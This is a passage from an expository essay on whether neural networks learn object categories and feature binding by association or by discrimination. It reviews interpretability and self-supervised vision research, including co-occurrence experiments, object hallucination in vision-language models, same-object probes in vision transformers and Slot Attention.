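Järve and colleagues tracked the layer in which each feature was easiest to detect during training. Features moved towards earlier layers much more often than towards later ones, mostly in the first part of training, and the later layers stabilised first. So a feature can first appear in a late layer and only afterwards become available in earlier ones. This makes it more plausible that a crude response to dogs could develop before the exact snout and fur detectors in the layers below it. But they found no clear link between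 a feature's movement and whether it stood for a category, so they didn't show this for dogs in particular.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found what looks like the opposite order in language models. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that represents several copies of a network with a single set of latents. Each copy has its own encoder and decoder weights, but the latents are shared, so researchers can follow a latent from one copy to the next without matching separate dictionaries.

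Bayazit and colleagues studied how the language model Pythia-1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the students laugh". They compared copies trained on one billion, four billion and 286 billion tokens. For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall without it, then calculated each copy's share of this effect.

A latent that detects the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect in the earliest copy and 15% in the last. A latent for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had 2% in the earliest copy and 68% in the middle one. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect in the last copy. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model builds more abstract features out of ones tied to particular tokens.

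The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. They hand-labelled only the ten latents that mattered most in each copy, for a task about grammar rather than objects. The change also didn't always go in one direction. A latent for the word "woman" had 55% of its effect in the earliest copy, 10% in the middle one and 34% in the last.

The two orders can also be compatible, because "narrow" means something different in each. A feature for "-ans" is narrow in that it depends on one piece of spelling, which the tokenizer supplies ready-made. But it is active for many words with little in common except that ending, so it doesn't pick out a narrow kind of thing. When the model later responds to "students" and "bloggers" alike, it groups words that are spelled differently but used similarly in sentences. Here association forms a broad category from smaller units, as Mill would have expected. The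 model may well have separated nouns from verbs much earlier, since the first copy in this comparison had already been trained on a billion tokens.

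## What happens when the objects that appear together are changed?

If co-occurrence helps a network learn object categories, changing which objects appear together should change how well it learns them. Aubret and colleagues tested this on networks that learn by matching two crops of a photograph. They estimated that about 15% of these pairs show different kinds of object. The estimate is rough because they used a trained classifier to label the crops, and it may mislabel one that shows only a bit of fur. But their examples include clear mismatches, such as a hedgehog paired with grass.

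### Which part of the network links forks to plates?

These networks have two parts. The backbone turns a crop into an embedding, and the projection head, a few layers on top, turns that embedding into another one. The loss compares only the head's outputs. After training, researchers usually discard the head because the backbone's embeddings work better for tasks such as naming objects.

Aubret and colleagues tested which part records what goes with what:

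1. A program cut single objects out of photographs and removed everything around them. One set, COCO-THINGS, has 736 of these cut-outs from 53 categories.
2. In a separate collection of everyday scenes, the researchers counted how often each pair of categories appeared together.
3. They averaged the embeddings of each category's cut-outs and measured how similar each pair of averages was.
4. They compared the two rankings of pairs using Kendall's tau.

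Kendall's tau compares two pairs of objects at a time, such as fork–knife and fork–boat. The rankings agree on them if the pair that appears together more often also has the more similar embeddings.

tau = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of comparisons)

DINO's score, multiplied by 100, was 9.0 in the backbone and 33.4 in the best layer of the head. If we ignore ties, the rankings agreed in about 55% of comparisons for the backbone and 67% for the head. The fork's picture contained no knife, so the network couldn't have taken the link between fork and knife from that picture. Although forks and knives look alike, a link based on looks alone should have been at least as strong in the backbone as in the head.

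The researchers also checked how often a cut-out's embedding was closer to another example of its own category than to examples of other categories. Here the backbone did better:

| Network | Co-occurrence score, backbone | Co-occurrence score, best head layer | Right category, backbone | Right category, last head layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 (contrastive), ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 90.0% | 78.6% |
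| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 89.9% | 71.7% |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 87.4% | 72.8% |
| MoCoV3, vision transformer | 6.5 | 14.8 | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 9.0 | 33.4 | 92.9% | 86.0% |

The comparison of co-occurrence scores somewhat favours the head, because the head's score is the best of several layers. The gap was much smaller on two other sets of objects. DINO's score rose from 19.3 in the backbone to 22.4 in the head on one set, and from 39.8 to 43.3 on the other, where BYOL's head did slightly worse than its backbone. The networks that Aubret and colleagues trained themselves provide better evidence. BYOL scored 2.3 on COCO-THINGS with a single linear layer as its head and 22.5 with a full head.

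People also seem to group objects that appear together. In a large collection of judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, categories that people treated as similar also tended to appear together in scenes. In every network, at least one layer of the head matched these judgements better than the backbone did, although for DINO the scores were only slightly different, at 31.1 and 30.5.

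When it processes an input, the network therefore distinguishes forks from plates in the backbone before it links them in the head. It may not have learned to do these in the same order. Training passes gradients from the head back to the backbone, so an objective that links objects may have helped shape the layers that distinguish them.

### Pairing elephants with boats

Trained networks whose heads matched natural co-occurrence better also tended to name ImageNet photographs better, with a correlation of 0.78 on COCO-THINGS. But a network that learns better in general may improve on both measures, so Aubret and colleagues controlled co-occurrence during training to test whether it helps by itself.

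They randomly assigned ImageNet's 1,000 categories to artificial contexts, so that elephants and boats might share one. With probability *p*, a training pair consisted of photographs from two different categories in the same context. Otherwise, it was the usual two views of one photograph. They trained SimCLR and DINO this way for 100 epochs.

With 300 contexts, raising p from 0 to 0.3 increased accuracy on ImageNet categories by up to 5.52 points. Accuracy fell at higher values of p, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy also improved when there were more contexts with fewer categories in each.

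Pairing elephants with boats during training probably helps a network recognise elephants because different elephants come to share partners. In ordinary training, photographs of two different elephants are never paired. Here, both are sometimes paired with boats, and as with words in word2vec, things that share partners end up with similar representations. Aubret and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the fall at high values of *p*. In a context of elephants, boats and clocks with *p* = 0.3, an elephant photograph is paired with itself 70% of the time, with boats 15% and with clocks 15%. With *p* = 0.7, the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, so most pairs train the network to treat the whole context as one thing.

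The random contexts are the experiment's main strength. Forks and knives share a shape and a background, so a network could benefit from seeing them together for many reasons, but elephants and clocks have little in common except that the researchers placed them together.

However, the program that made the pairs needed ImageNet's labels to know which photographs showed elephants. With 300 contexts, knowing a photograph's context narrows 1,000 categories down to about three, so the pairs gave the network a lot of information from human labels. This would also explain why more contexts helped. Real scenes pair objects without labels, since people put forks next to plates, but real objects appear together much less regularly. The gain in ordinary training could be far smaller than 5.52 points.

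The p = 0 condition also included some association, because its crops came from ordinary photographs, in which a mug and some food could already form a pair. So the experiment shows the effect of adding more association between objects, and we don't know how well the network would have learned without any.

This is good evidence that association between things can help a learner tell them apart, as James thought when he wrote about claret and burgundy. But the elephants were distinct before training started, because people had already framed and named them. Mill's theory requires association to form the concept of an elephant in the first place, and pairing elephants with boats can't test whether it does when both are already distinct.

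### Joining what comes next

Things can also appear close together in time, as the views of a single object did for the chicks. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on about 3,600 hours of video that 931 people recorded with head-mounted cameras. For most of the video, another network predicted where the wearer was looking, and a program cropped each frame around that spot. A contrastive loss then trained the networks to represent crops from up to three seconds apart similarly. For comparison, other networks learned from whole frames without pairing them across time.

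The new training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising particular objects from 59.0% to 67.0%. Its accuracy on fine categories, such as models of car, rose from 33.8% to 38.4%, and on broader categories from 45.7% to 46.9%. But a vision transformer's accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 44.5% to 39.8% when it was trained the same way. Cropping removes much of the background, which matters more for recognising scenes than objects.

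Pairing crops across time can join two views of one object or two different objects. Successive crops show the same mug while the wearer looks at it, but a pair may contain both the mug and the kettle if the wearer's eyes jump between them. Recognition improved when Schaumlöffel and colleagues left out pairs that spanned the fastest eye movements, which suggests that pairs showing the same object were more useful.

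Even so, pairing across time also brought objects from the same setting closer together. The researchers compared each network's embeddings with embeddings built only from co-occurrence counts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Pairing across time raised the vision transformer's score from 0.41 to 0.48 but hardly changed the ResNet-50's.

The wearers mostly looked at things they already recognised, which may have helped the network separate objects. With a ResNet-50, crops around the predicted gaze led to 67.0% accuracy on particular objects, compared with 62.8% for crops from the middle of the frame. But crops around visually prominent spots led to 65.9%, so much of this benefit may not depend on the wearers recognising what they looked at.

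### Joining parts to a whole

Mill's problem was how smaller pieces become one thing. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2025), in *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, came closer to that problem by adding a term to BYOL's loss. The term pulls the embedding of each small region of a picture towards the embedding of a differently altered view of the whole picture. In the main version, a region covers at most about a fifth of the picture. The term pulls the embeddings of an elephant's trunk and tusk towards the same whole, and so towards each other.

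On photographs from 100 categories, accuracy depended on how many regions of each picture the loss joined to the whole:

| Regions joined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% |
| 1 | 84.2% |
| 4 | 86.5% |
| 16 | 87.3% |
| 64 | 87.7% |
| 196 | 87.6% |

On the full ImageNet, accuracy rose from BYOL's 70.1% to 71.5%. The method also made it easier to recognise a picture from some of its parts, much as the smell of Bain's rose alone brings back the whole flower. When the researchers discarded between half and nine-tenths of the region embeddings, ordinary BYOL was right 54.5% of the time on average, compared with 60.4% for the new method using the same kind of network.

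But the network hardly needed to represent how the parts fit together. A plain average of the region embeddings, which ignores their order, still gave an accuracy of 71.2%. Association between parts can therefore produce a good category for elephants even if the network doesn't represent that the trunk is attached to the head. The "whole" in this method is the entire picture, so training also pulls the representation of the grass around the elephant towards that of the whole.

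### What does association cost?

A network that has learned which objects appear together can use an object's surroundings to recognise it, but unusual surroundings can then mislead it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original object from each background and pasted in a cut-out object. They measured how far the new object was from the original by averaging the distance between their categories across ten trained classifiers.

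All 35 networks tested became less accurate as this distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the closest and the furthest combinations. The decline remained when the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for visible edges around the cut-out. But it depended on how they measured distance. Distances taken from WordNet gave a different curve, and on some backgrounds, more often ones with human surroundings, unusual objects were easier to recognise.

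Six representative networks still named the object correctly 13.3% of the time when it was removed from the photograph, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. Their accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 percentage points when the object was shown on a plain background instead of in the original photograph, so they relied mainly on the object.

These results fit both sides of the dispute. A network might have separate features for elephants and savanna and associate them, so that the savanna feature raises its score for "elephant". Or its elephant feature might also respond to savanna because training seldom required the network to separate the two, which is what James would have expected.

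Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show the first kind of error more clearly because they can name an absent object that usually appears with the ones shown. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, took 500 photographs from a collection widely used to train these models and covered one object in each with a black patch. They then asked whether the object was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for only 49.0% of the covered objects, although it answered "yes" for 95.4% of the visible ones. Larger models weren't necessarily better, since the smallest version of Qwen2-VL correctly answered "no" for 94.2% of the covered objects and the largest for only 64.2%.

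A black patch is a slightly unfair test, since a person who sees one at the end of a dog's lead might also say that the picture contains a dog. But Li and colleagues found a similar bias without asking about a covered object. As a model described a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control, it gave "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than absent objects that seldom appear with a remote control. The model had evidently learned to treat the remote control and the television as separate objects, and the first prompted it to recall the second. This failure of recall therefore reveals little about how the model first learned to treat either one as a single object.

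Association can also make a model overlook an object that is present. *ORIC* (2025) tested four models on 50 ordinary questions about whether an object was in a picture, and they scored between 96 and 100 out of 100. It then asked about objects that were present but didn't suit the scene, or that suited the scene but were absent. The pictures and correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy dropped substantially.

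Leading questions can also cause false reports, as when a model is asked what colour the chair is and there is no chair. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) separates this effect from that of co-occurrence. False reports also seem to be becoming less common. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares models from the past decade and reports that recent multimodal models very seldom described absent objects.

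### Can researchers correct the error inside the network?

Li and colleagues used linear probes to find where in the model the errors about covered objects arose. A probe on the language model's last layer was correct about 94.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. This suggests that the correct information often reached the last layer but the output layer failed to use it, although a probe that detects only one category has an easier task than a model that must answer any question. They therefore retrained only the output layer, about 2% of the model's weights, to make false descriptions less likely, and report that models of several sizes then mentioned fewer absent objects.

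Other methods change the activations instead. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) removes the strongest directions that image embeddings share with text. The model had often reported people, cups or bottles at dining tables that had none, and it did so much less after this change. According to *Dr. No* (2026), a method called SAVE reduces such errors by adjusting sparse autoencoder latents linked to visual processing.

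Bersch and colleagues tried a correction that uses where the evidence is. In a vision transformer, many patches sometimes pointed to the right object even though the final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right category was among the network's top five. The researchers therefore switched to the second choice if three conditions held:

1. The network's scores for its first two choices were close.
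2. The patches that supported the second choice formed a tighter cluster than those that supported the first.
3. The two categories weren't close relatives.

On 75,000 composite pictures, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It also happened to correct some other errors, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using the same pictures, so this gain is probably overstated, although the rule also helped in four other transformers.

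The rule works because an object's patches usually lie close together, so it relies on the layout of the picture, not on which things usually appear together. It can't help when few patches point to the object, and these cases accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

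## How does a network represent which features belong to the same object?

Suppose one picture shows a red square next to a blue circle, and another shows a blue square next to a red circle. Both pictures contain red, blue, a square and a circle. A network that represented only these four features would give both pictures the same embedding, so it couldn't tell which colour goes with which shape, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

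We can write each object as a list of four numbers, which stand for red, blue, square and circle. Adding up the objects in each picture gives

red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Longer or more complicated feature vectors wouldn't help, because both pictures add up the same four vectors in a different order.

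A code for pairs solves the problem. For each object, we multiply its colour numbers by its shape numbers, and only then add up the objects:

| Picture | Red × square | Red × circle | Blue × square | Blue × circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The multiplication has to come before the addition. If we add up the colours and the shapes and then multiply the totals, all four products are 1 in both pictures. A list of pairs also needs more numbers than a list of features. With eight colours and eight shapes, it needs 64 instead of 16.

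A model makes a binding error when it detects features that are present but assigns them to the wrong object, which is different from reporting an object that is absent. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that was given a grid of simple drawings and reported a triangle with an X inside. The grid contained both the triangle and the X, but in neighbouring cells. The model made far fewer such mistakes when it was given each cell as a separate image.

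### Why can't co-occurrence bind a colour to a shape?

Fire engines are usually red, and a network can learn this lasting association from many photographs, but the color of a square can change from one picture to the next. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) attributes a similar distinction to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who contrasted bindings in long-term memory with those in short-term working memory.

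If a dataset contains equal numbers of our two pictures, then half of all the objects are red, half are squares, and a quarter are red squares, as we would expect by chance. The PMI of red and square is therefore zero, as it is for every other pairing of colour and shape. So the network cannot use these counts to match red with the square.

If nine pictures in ten showed the red square and the blue circle, the PMI of red and square would rise to log 1.8, or 0.59. A network that relied on this would match red with the square every time, without using the location of the red. It would be right on 90% of the pictures and wrong on the rest.

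### Can shared position hold the features together?

An associationist can reply that location links red to square, just as it linked each collar to a dog. The network would associate red and square with the left of the picture, and blue and circle with the right. It would still encode pairs, but of features and places, so it could distinguish our two pictures without pairing any colour directly with a shape. A vision transformer seems well suited to this because it has an embedding for each patch of the image.

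The reply works when each object has a place to itself. But a dog covers many patches, so the network must also work out which patches belong to the same dog. In our photograph of two dogs, grouping patches by nearness would join the brown head and tail to the white dog between them. The network needs some way to represent that two separate patches belong to one object.

### Do patch embeddings contain a same-object signal?

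Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the coffee mug, looked for such a signal in several vision transformers. Some architectures, such as Slot Attention, have a built-in mechanism for dividing a scene into objects, but these transformers don't. The researchers took the embeddings of two patches from one photograph and trained a probe to predict whether both patches lay on the same object, according to outlines drawn by people:

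probability of the same object = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two embeddings, b is a constant, and W is a table of learned weights. The probe is called quadratic because it multiplies numbers in x by numbers in y and adds up the weighted products.

A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two. Suppose a patch on the brown dog scores *p* and one on the white dog scores *q*. Two brown patches get 2*p*, two white ones get 2*q*, and a mixed pair gets *p* + *q*. The mixed pair is always halfway between the others, so it can't have the lowest score. Adding fails here as it did for the coloured shapes, and the quadratic probes did much better in practice.

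Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. These were the best results for each network:

| Network | Accuracy | Position of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.39 |
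| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.13 |

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and MAE learns to restore hidden patches. Since all these networks have similar architectures, Li and colleagues concluded that binding depends on the training objective.

The quadratic probe used more than category information, since it did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the two. Li and colleagues also made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2, the quadratic probe grouped patches that looked alike. In middle layers, it grouped the patches of each car separately, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object.

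### What happens when researchers disturb the signal?

Li and colleagues assumed that each patch embedding is the sum of a feature part, such as colour and texture, and a binding part. If two cars are identical, matching patches should have nearly the same feature part, so subtracting one embedding from the other should leave mainly the difference in binding. They did this with four identical cars, comparing three with the fourth. The differences formed a separate cluster for each car, and three dimensions were enough to separate the clusters. They concluded that the same-object signal occupies only a small part of the embedding.

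But the cars were also in different places, with every patch of one car the same distance and direction from the matching patch of another. A simple code for location might therefore produce the same clusters. In their method, Li and colleagues count such differences in position as part of binding.

To test whether the binding part matters, they didn't delete it but shuffled it among the patches of a photograph. In another test, they replaced each patch's binding part with the average over the object it really belonged to. They then retrained a small network to mark out the categories or the individual objects in each photograph, and measured its overlap with human outlines:

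| Task | Unchanged | Binding part shuffled | Binding part averaged over the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking categories | 44.1% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Marking individual objects | 35.1% | 28.2% | 37.0% |

Shuffling impaired the marking of individual objects more, as we would expect if this part of the embedding helps to separate them. DINO's training loss also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675. But shuffling gives each patch information that belongs to another patch, so it may do more harm than removing the information would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that binding improves performance on such tasks.

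### Is the signal more than nearness and category?

Two patches on the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well just by linking neighbours. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for this by comparing pairs of patches on one object with pairs split between two objects of the same category, at the same distance and in the same direction. For example, if two patches of one zebra are three squares apart, the test includes patches of two different zebras that are also three squares apart.

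The paper measures how often a pair of patches from the same object scores higher than a pair from different objects. Guessing would score 0.5. Scoring pairs only by how close together the patches were gave 0.79, but did no better than guessing once same-object and different-object pairs were matched for distance. With distances matched, the similarity of the two patch embeddings scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks.

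Attention contained a clearer signal. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and in each head every patch has a query, a key and a value. The head compares a patch's query with the keys of all the patches to determine how much of each patch's value it takes in. In DINOv2, the attention between two patches scored 0.80 in the best head, while the similarity of their values scored 0.64. In heads that were good at separating individuals, the values contained more information about category.

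The paper also measures the average location from which a patch takes information, which it calls the patch's "attention address". Patches on the same object tended to have similar addresses, even if they looked different. In photographs of several people, comparing addresses scored 0.94 at identifying whether parts such as a head and a torso belonged to the same person, while comparing the similarity of their embeddings scored 0.65. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address but hardly changed the other copy's.

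The researchers could also redirect a head. Part of each query predicts where the head will take information from. When they replaced this part of the query for a patch on one person with the same part from a patch on another person, the head took information mainly from the second person. An equally large change to the rest of the query had little effect. Later heads still grouped the patch with the first person, so the intervention changed what one head did but not how the whole network divided the scene.

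Addresses partly support the associationist's reply, since a common place connects the patches of an object. But the patches don't have to be in that place, so a brown dog's head and tail could share an address even with a white dog between them. Addresses also don't fully explain the grouping, because a patch's query already depends on what earlier layers have computed about the scene.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found clearer limits in the patch embeddings. Singal used a probe like Li and colleagues' on DINOv3. The estimated probability that two patches of one object belonged together was 0.74 when they were fewer than three patches apart, but between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the object's size, when they were 15 to 22 patches apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category, such as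 two dogs, than two objects of different categories, such as a dog and a chair. This gap remained when Singal compared patches at equal distances.

Partly hidden objects caused no special difficulty once Singal compared objects of the same size. But a partly hidden object may still show only one connected piece, which is easier than a dog with its head and tail on opposite sides of another dog. Li and colleagues come closer to that case with a photograph of overlapping deer, where their probe separated the deer and linked disconnected parts of the same animal. We can't tell from one example how often a network succeeds.

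### What does a network use to group patches?

Nearness and similar colour are obvious clues that two patches belong to the same object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether an edge that continues smoothly from one patch to the next is another. Their pictures contained two identical blobs, so the probe couldn't separate them by shape or colour. They broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or rearranging them within each blob. The probes were usually more accurate on the intact blobs but still did far better than chance on the scrambled ones, so continuous edges were only one clue.

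They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that connected neighbouring patches more strongly when a curve continued across them. Replacing the output of five such heads with its average often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The four-month-olds in Kellman and Spelke's experiment apparently didn't use aligned edges unless the rod moved, but many of these networks learned from still photographs, which can't show parts moving together.

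A network must also separate objects from their background, which Martineau's account of the red ball left largely unexplained. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 networks with linear probes trained on ordinary photographs. Many of the probes still worked when the textures of both object and background were replaced with random ones, so the networks must have represented something about shape. The probes were more likely to classify a region as an object if it was surrounded or had edges that bulged outwards. The evidence for an effect of parallel edges was weaker, and there was no clear evidence for symmetry. Probes on untrained networks did much worse, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the results.

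Information about objects is also spread widely through a network. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compared patches by their queries, keys and values in every layer of DINO, and found that all three helped to pick out objects. Some useful heads were in layers 8 to 10 of 12, while a few in the last layer mostly added noise. Selecting the useful heads improved an existing method for locating objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, without further training. But this only separates objects from the background, so our two dogs could still come out as a single region.

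### Do people group the same patches?

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether both dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object, but took longer if those dots were further apart. So people also find distant parts of an object harder to connect, although they usually connect them correctly.

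The researchers then trained a small network to answer the same question from the embeddings of the two patches. It was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3 and 89.0% with DINOv2, compared with 70.6% and 72.2% for two supervised transformers and 50% for guessing. DINOv3's embeddings also best predicted how long the students took.

Adeli and colleagues continued training four supervised networks to name objects, but added a loss term that made the similarities between the networks' patches more like those in DINOv3. This raised the networks' accuracy on the dots by about 8 to 18 percentage points, so the similarities between patches matter for grouping. But the networks were trained to match DINOv3's similarities, so the experiment doesn't explain how DINOv3 learned them.

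MAE was right 80.7% of the time, well above the supervised transformers, whereas Li and colleagues had found that it scored below them. *Objects as Addresses* also found one of the strongest signals for individual objects in MAE's attention, while Singal's probe on its patch embeddings did little better than guessing. These studies used networks of different sizes and examined different layers. MAE may well represent which patches belong together in a form that some probes miss, so its low score in Li and colleagues' test is weak evidence that its training objective doesn't produce binding.

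### Do networks bind features as well as patches?

A network might know which patches belong to a square without knowing that the square is red. Huang and colleagues therefore defined binding in terms of features. For each picture, a feature code F lists which features are present, and an object code O lists which combinations are present. In our example, F contains red, blue, square and circle, while O contains either the red square and the blue circle or the other two objects. If Z is the network's embedding, then

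binding information = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before we look at the embedding, and H(O|Z) is what remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Some of this information may come just from knowing the features, so Huang and colleagues also subtract the feature information:

binding information beyond features = [H(O) − H(O|Z)] − [H(F) − H(F|Z)]

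If our two pictures are equally likely, H(F) is zero because both have the same features, and H(O) is one bit. We can recover that bit from the code for pairs but not from a sum of features.

Researchers can't calculate the uncertainty H(O|Z) directly, so they train a probe to predict the objects and use its loss as an estimate. The expected loss can't be lower than H(O|Z), so a poor probe can make a network's binding information look smaller than it is, but not larger.

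Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2 on pictures with 18 coloured shapes each, chosen from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. The uncertainty was 39.9 bits for the objects and 7.0 bits for the features. The top three rows of the table are for a single summary embedding of the whole picture:

| Probe | Binding information | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
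| Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Attention over all patch embeddings | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The linear probe found almost nothing beyond the features. The quadratic probe did nearly as well as the much larger deep network, so most of the binding information that probes could find was in products of numbers in the embedding. Huang and colleagues then made a quadratic probe use the same weights for red in every red object and for square in every square. This cut the number of weights to a sixth but raised the loss only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. The summary embedding therefore seems to contain something like our code for pairs of colours and shapes, though an incomplete one.

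The patch embeddings contained nearly all the binding information. But the shapes in these pictures never overlapped, so the probe only had to find a place that was both red and square. An associationist could therefore explain the result by shared position alone.

Another set of pictures showed solid objects on a surface. With the camera lower, the objects hid more of one another, and the binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. The apparent conflict with Singal's result for partly hidden objects may arise because Singal's probe compared pairs of visible patches, while Huang and colleagues used the summary embedding together with the average of all the patches. Averaging loses much of the information about which patch had which feature. A network might link the visible patches of a partly hidden cube correctly without preserving in the summary which colour belongs to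 the cube.

Photographs of ordinary scenes gave broadly similar results. Across three networks, 40% to 47% of the binding information went beyond features. Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, so these networks may not use all of it.

### How does a language model keep two people apart?

A language model that reads "Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris" must connect Bob with Paris for the length of that text, even if the two names never occurred together in its training data. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that the model adds a kind of label, called a binding ID, to the activations for Alice and Shanghai, and a different one to those for Bob and Paris. Researchers can make the model swap the cities by editing these labels.

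*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that position in the text isn't the only way for a model to find the right city. Suppose we ask where Bob lives:

- With a positional mechanism, the model works out that Bob is in the second pair and retrieves the city from that pair.
- With a lexical mechanism, it looks for the pair that contains Bob.
- With a reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "Paris". This fails if researchers move the pointer into a text that doesn't contain the word.

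Work from 2026 extends the idea to pictures. *Objects as Addresses* cites two studies in which vision-language models use spatial labels. The models in one study use the labels to retrieve particular objects, and those in the other use them to reason about where objects are.

A language model receives words already separated, so the problem of two overlapping dogs doesn't arise. But the model still has to bind words temporarily, and here too, the lasting associations of "Bob" and "Paris" don't determine which words belong together.

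### Is a same-object signal association or discrimination?

A trained network computes a same-object signal anew for each picture, whereas association and discrimination are ways of learning. The signal also joins and separates patches in a single step. If the network assigns every patch to one of two dogs, it links the brown head to the brown tail and separates both from the white dog. So the signal is a relation among the parts of one scene, and we can't classify it as only joining or only separating.

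The dispute between association and discrimination is still relevant to how the network learned to compute the signal, and association is a plausible source. In many photographs, patches connected by a continuous edge belong to the same object, and the contents of one help predict the contents of the other. A network could learn this regularity from co-occurrence and apply it to two dogs it had never seen. Co-occurrence would then supply a general rule for binding, even though it can't determine which patches belong together in a particular picture.

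Discrimination could also teach a network which features belong to the same object, since a network that confuses the parts of two objects may fail to tell similar scenes apart. Comparing training objectives doesn't settle whether association or discrimination is more important. CLIP's objective requires it to reject wrong candidates and DINO's main objective doesn't, yet probes find a same-object signal in both. Almost all of this evidence comes from fully trained networks, so it can't show which kind of learning came first.

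A signal about pairs of patches also doesn't guarantee that all the parts of an object are grouped together. If a dog's head belongs with its flank and its flank with its tail, then the head must belong with the tail. But the signal can link the first two pairs without linking the third, and Singal's results suggest that this often happens with large objects, because the links between distant patches are weak. A shared label or address avoids this problem, since all the patches that have it belong together, however far apart they are.

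Such a label is like Hume's "unknown something", because it has no colour or shape of its own but holds together the features that do. In Li and colleagues' picture of the red cars, the network's early layers responded to surface appearance, and only the middle layers separated the individual cars. Within a single pass through the network, at least, this order is closer to Hume's, in which the qualities come first, than to Martineau's.

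## Does the division of a scene into objects have to be supplied?

The same-object signal in ordinary vision transformers doesn't provide a list of the objects in a picture. To get such a list, researchers have built the division into objects into a network's architecture, derived it from motion in videos, or trained the network on outlines that people approved. If discrimination has to come before association, each of these methods should depend on a separating step that the network didn't learn.

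### How do slots divide a picture?

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a fixed number of slots. A slot is a list of numbers that should come to describe one object. Any slot can describe any object, so there is no special slot for dogs. The network learns by reconstructing pictures:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which includes a code for its position.
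2. Every slot starts as a random draw from the same bell curve.
3. The network scores each slot against each location, using a dot product of learned versions of the two.
4. At each location, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot takes the average of the picture's features, weighted by its shares, and a small learned network uses this average to update the slot.
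6. Steps 3 to 5 happen three times.
7. A decoder draws each slot separately, as a picture with a mask. The masks determine how much each slot's picture counts at each pixel of the final reconstruction, and training makes this reconstruction more like the original.

If s₁ to s_K are the scores of the K slots at one location, then

share of slot *k* = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

A slot can therefore gain a larger share of a location only if other slots lose some of theirs. Locatello and colleagues call this competition. In ordinary attention, the shares add up to 1 across locations instead, so every slot can attend to the same dog. *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations* (2022) shows an example in which several of a network's queries attended to the same large cubes. Slot Attention divided the scene more cleanly, although it tended to merge objects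 that were far apart.

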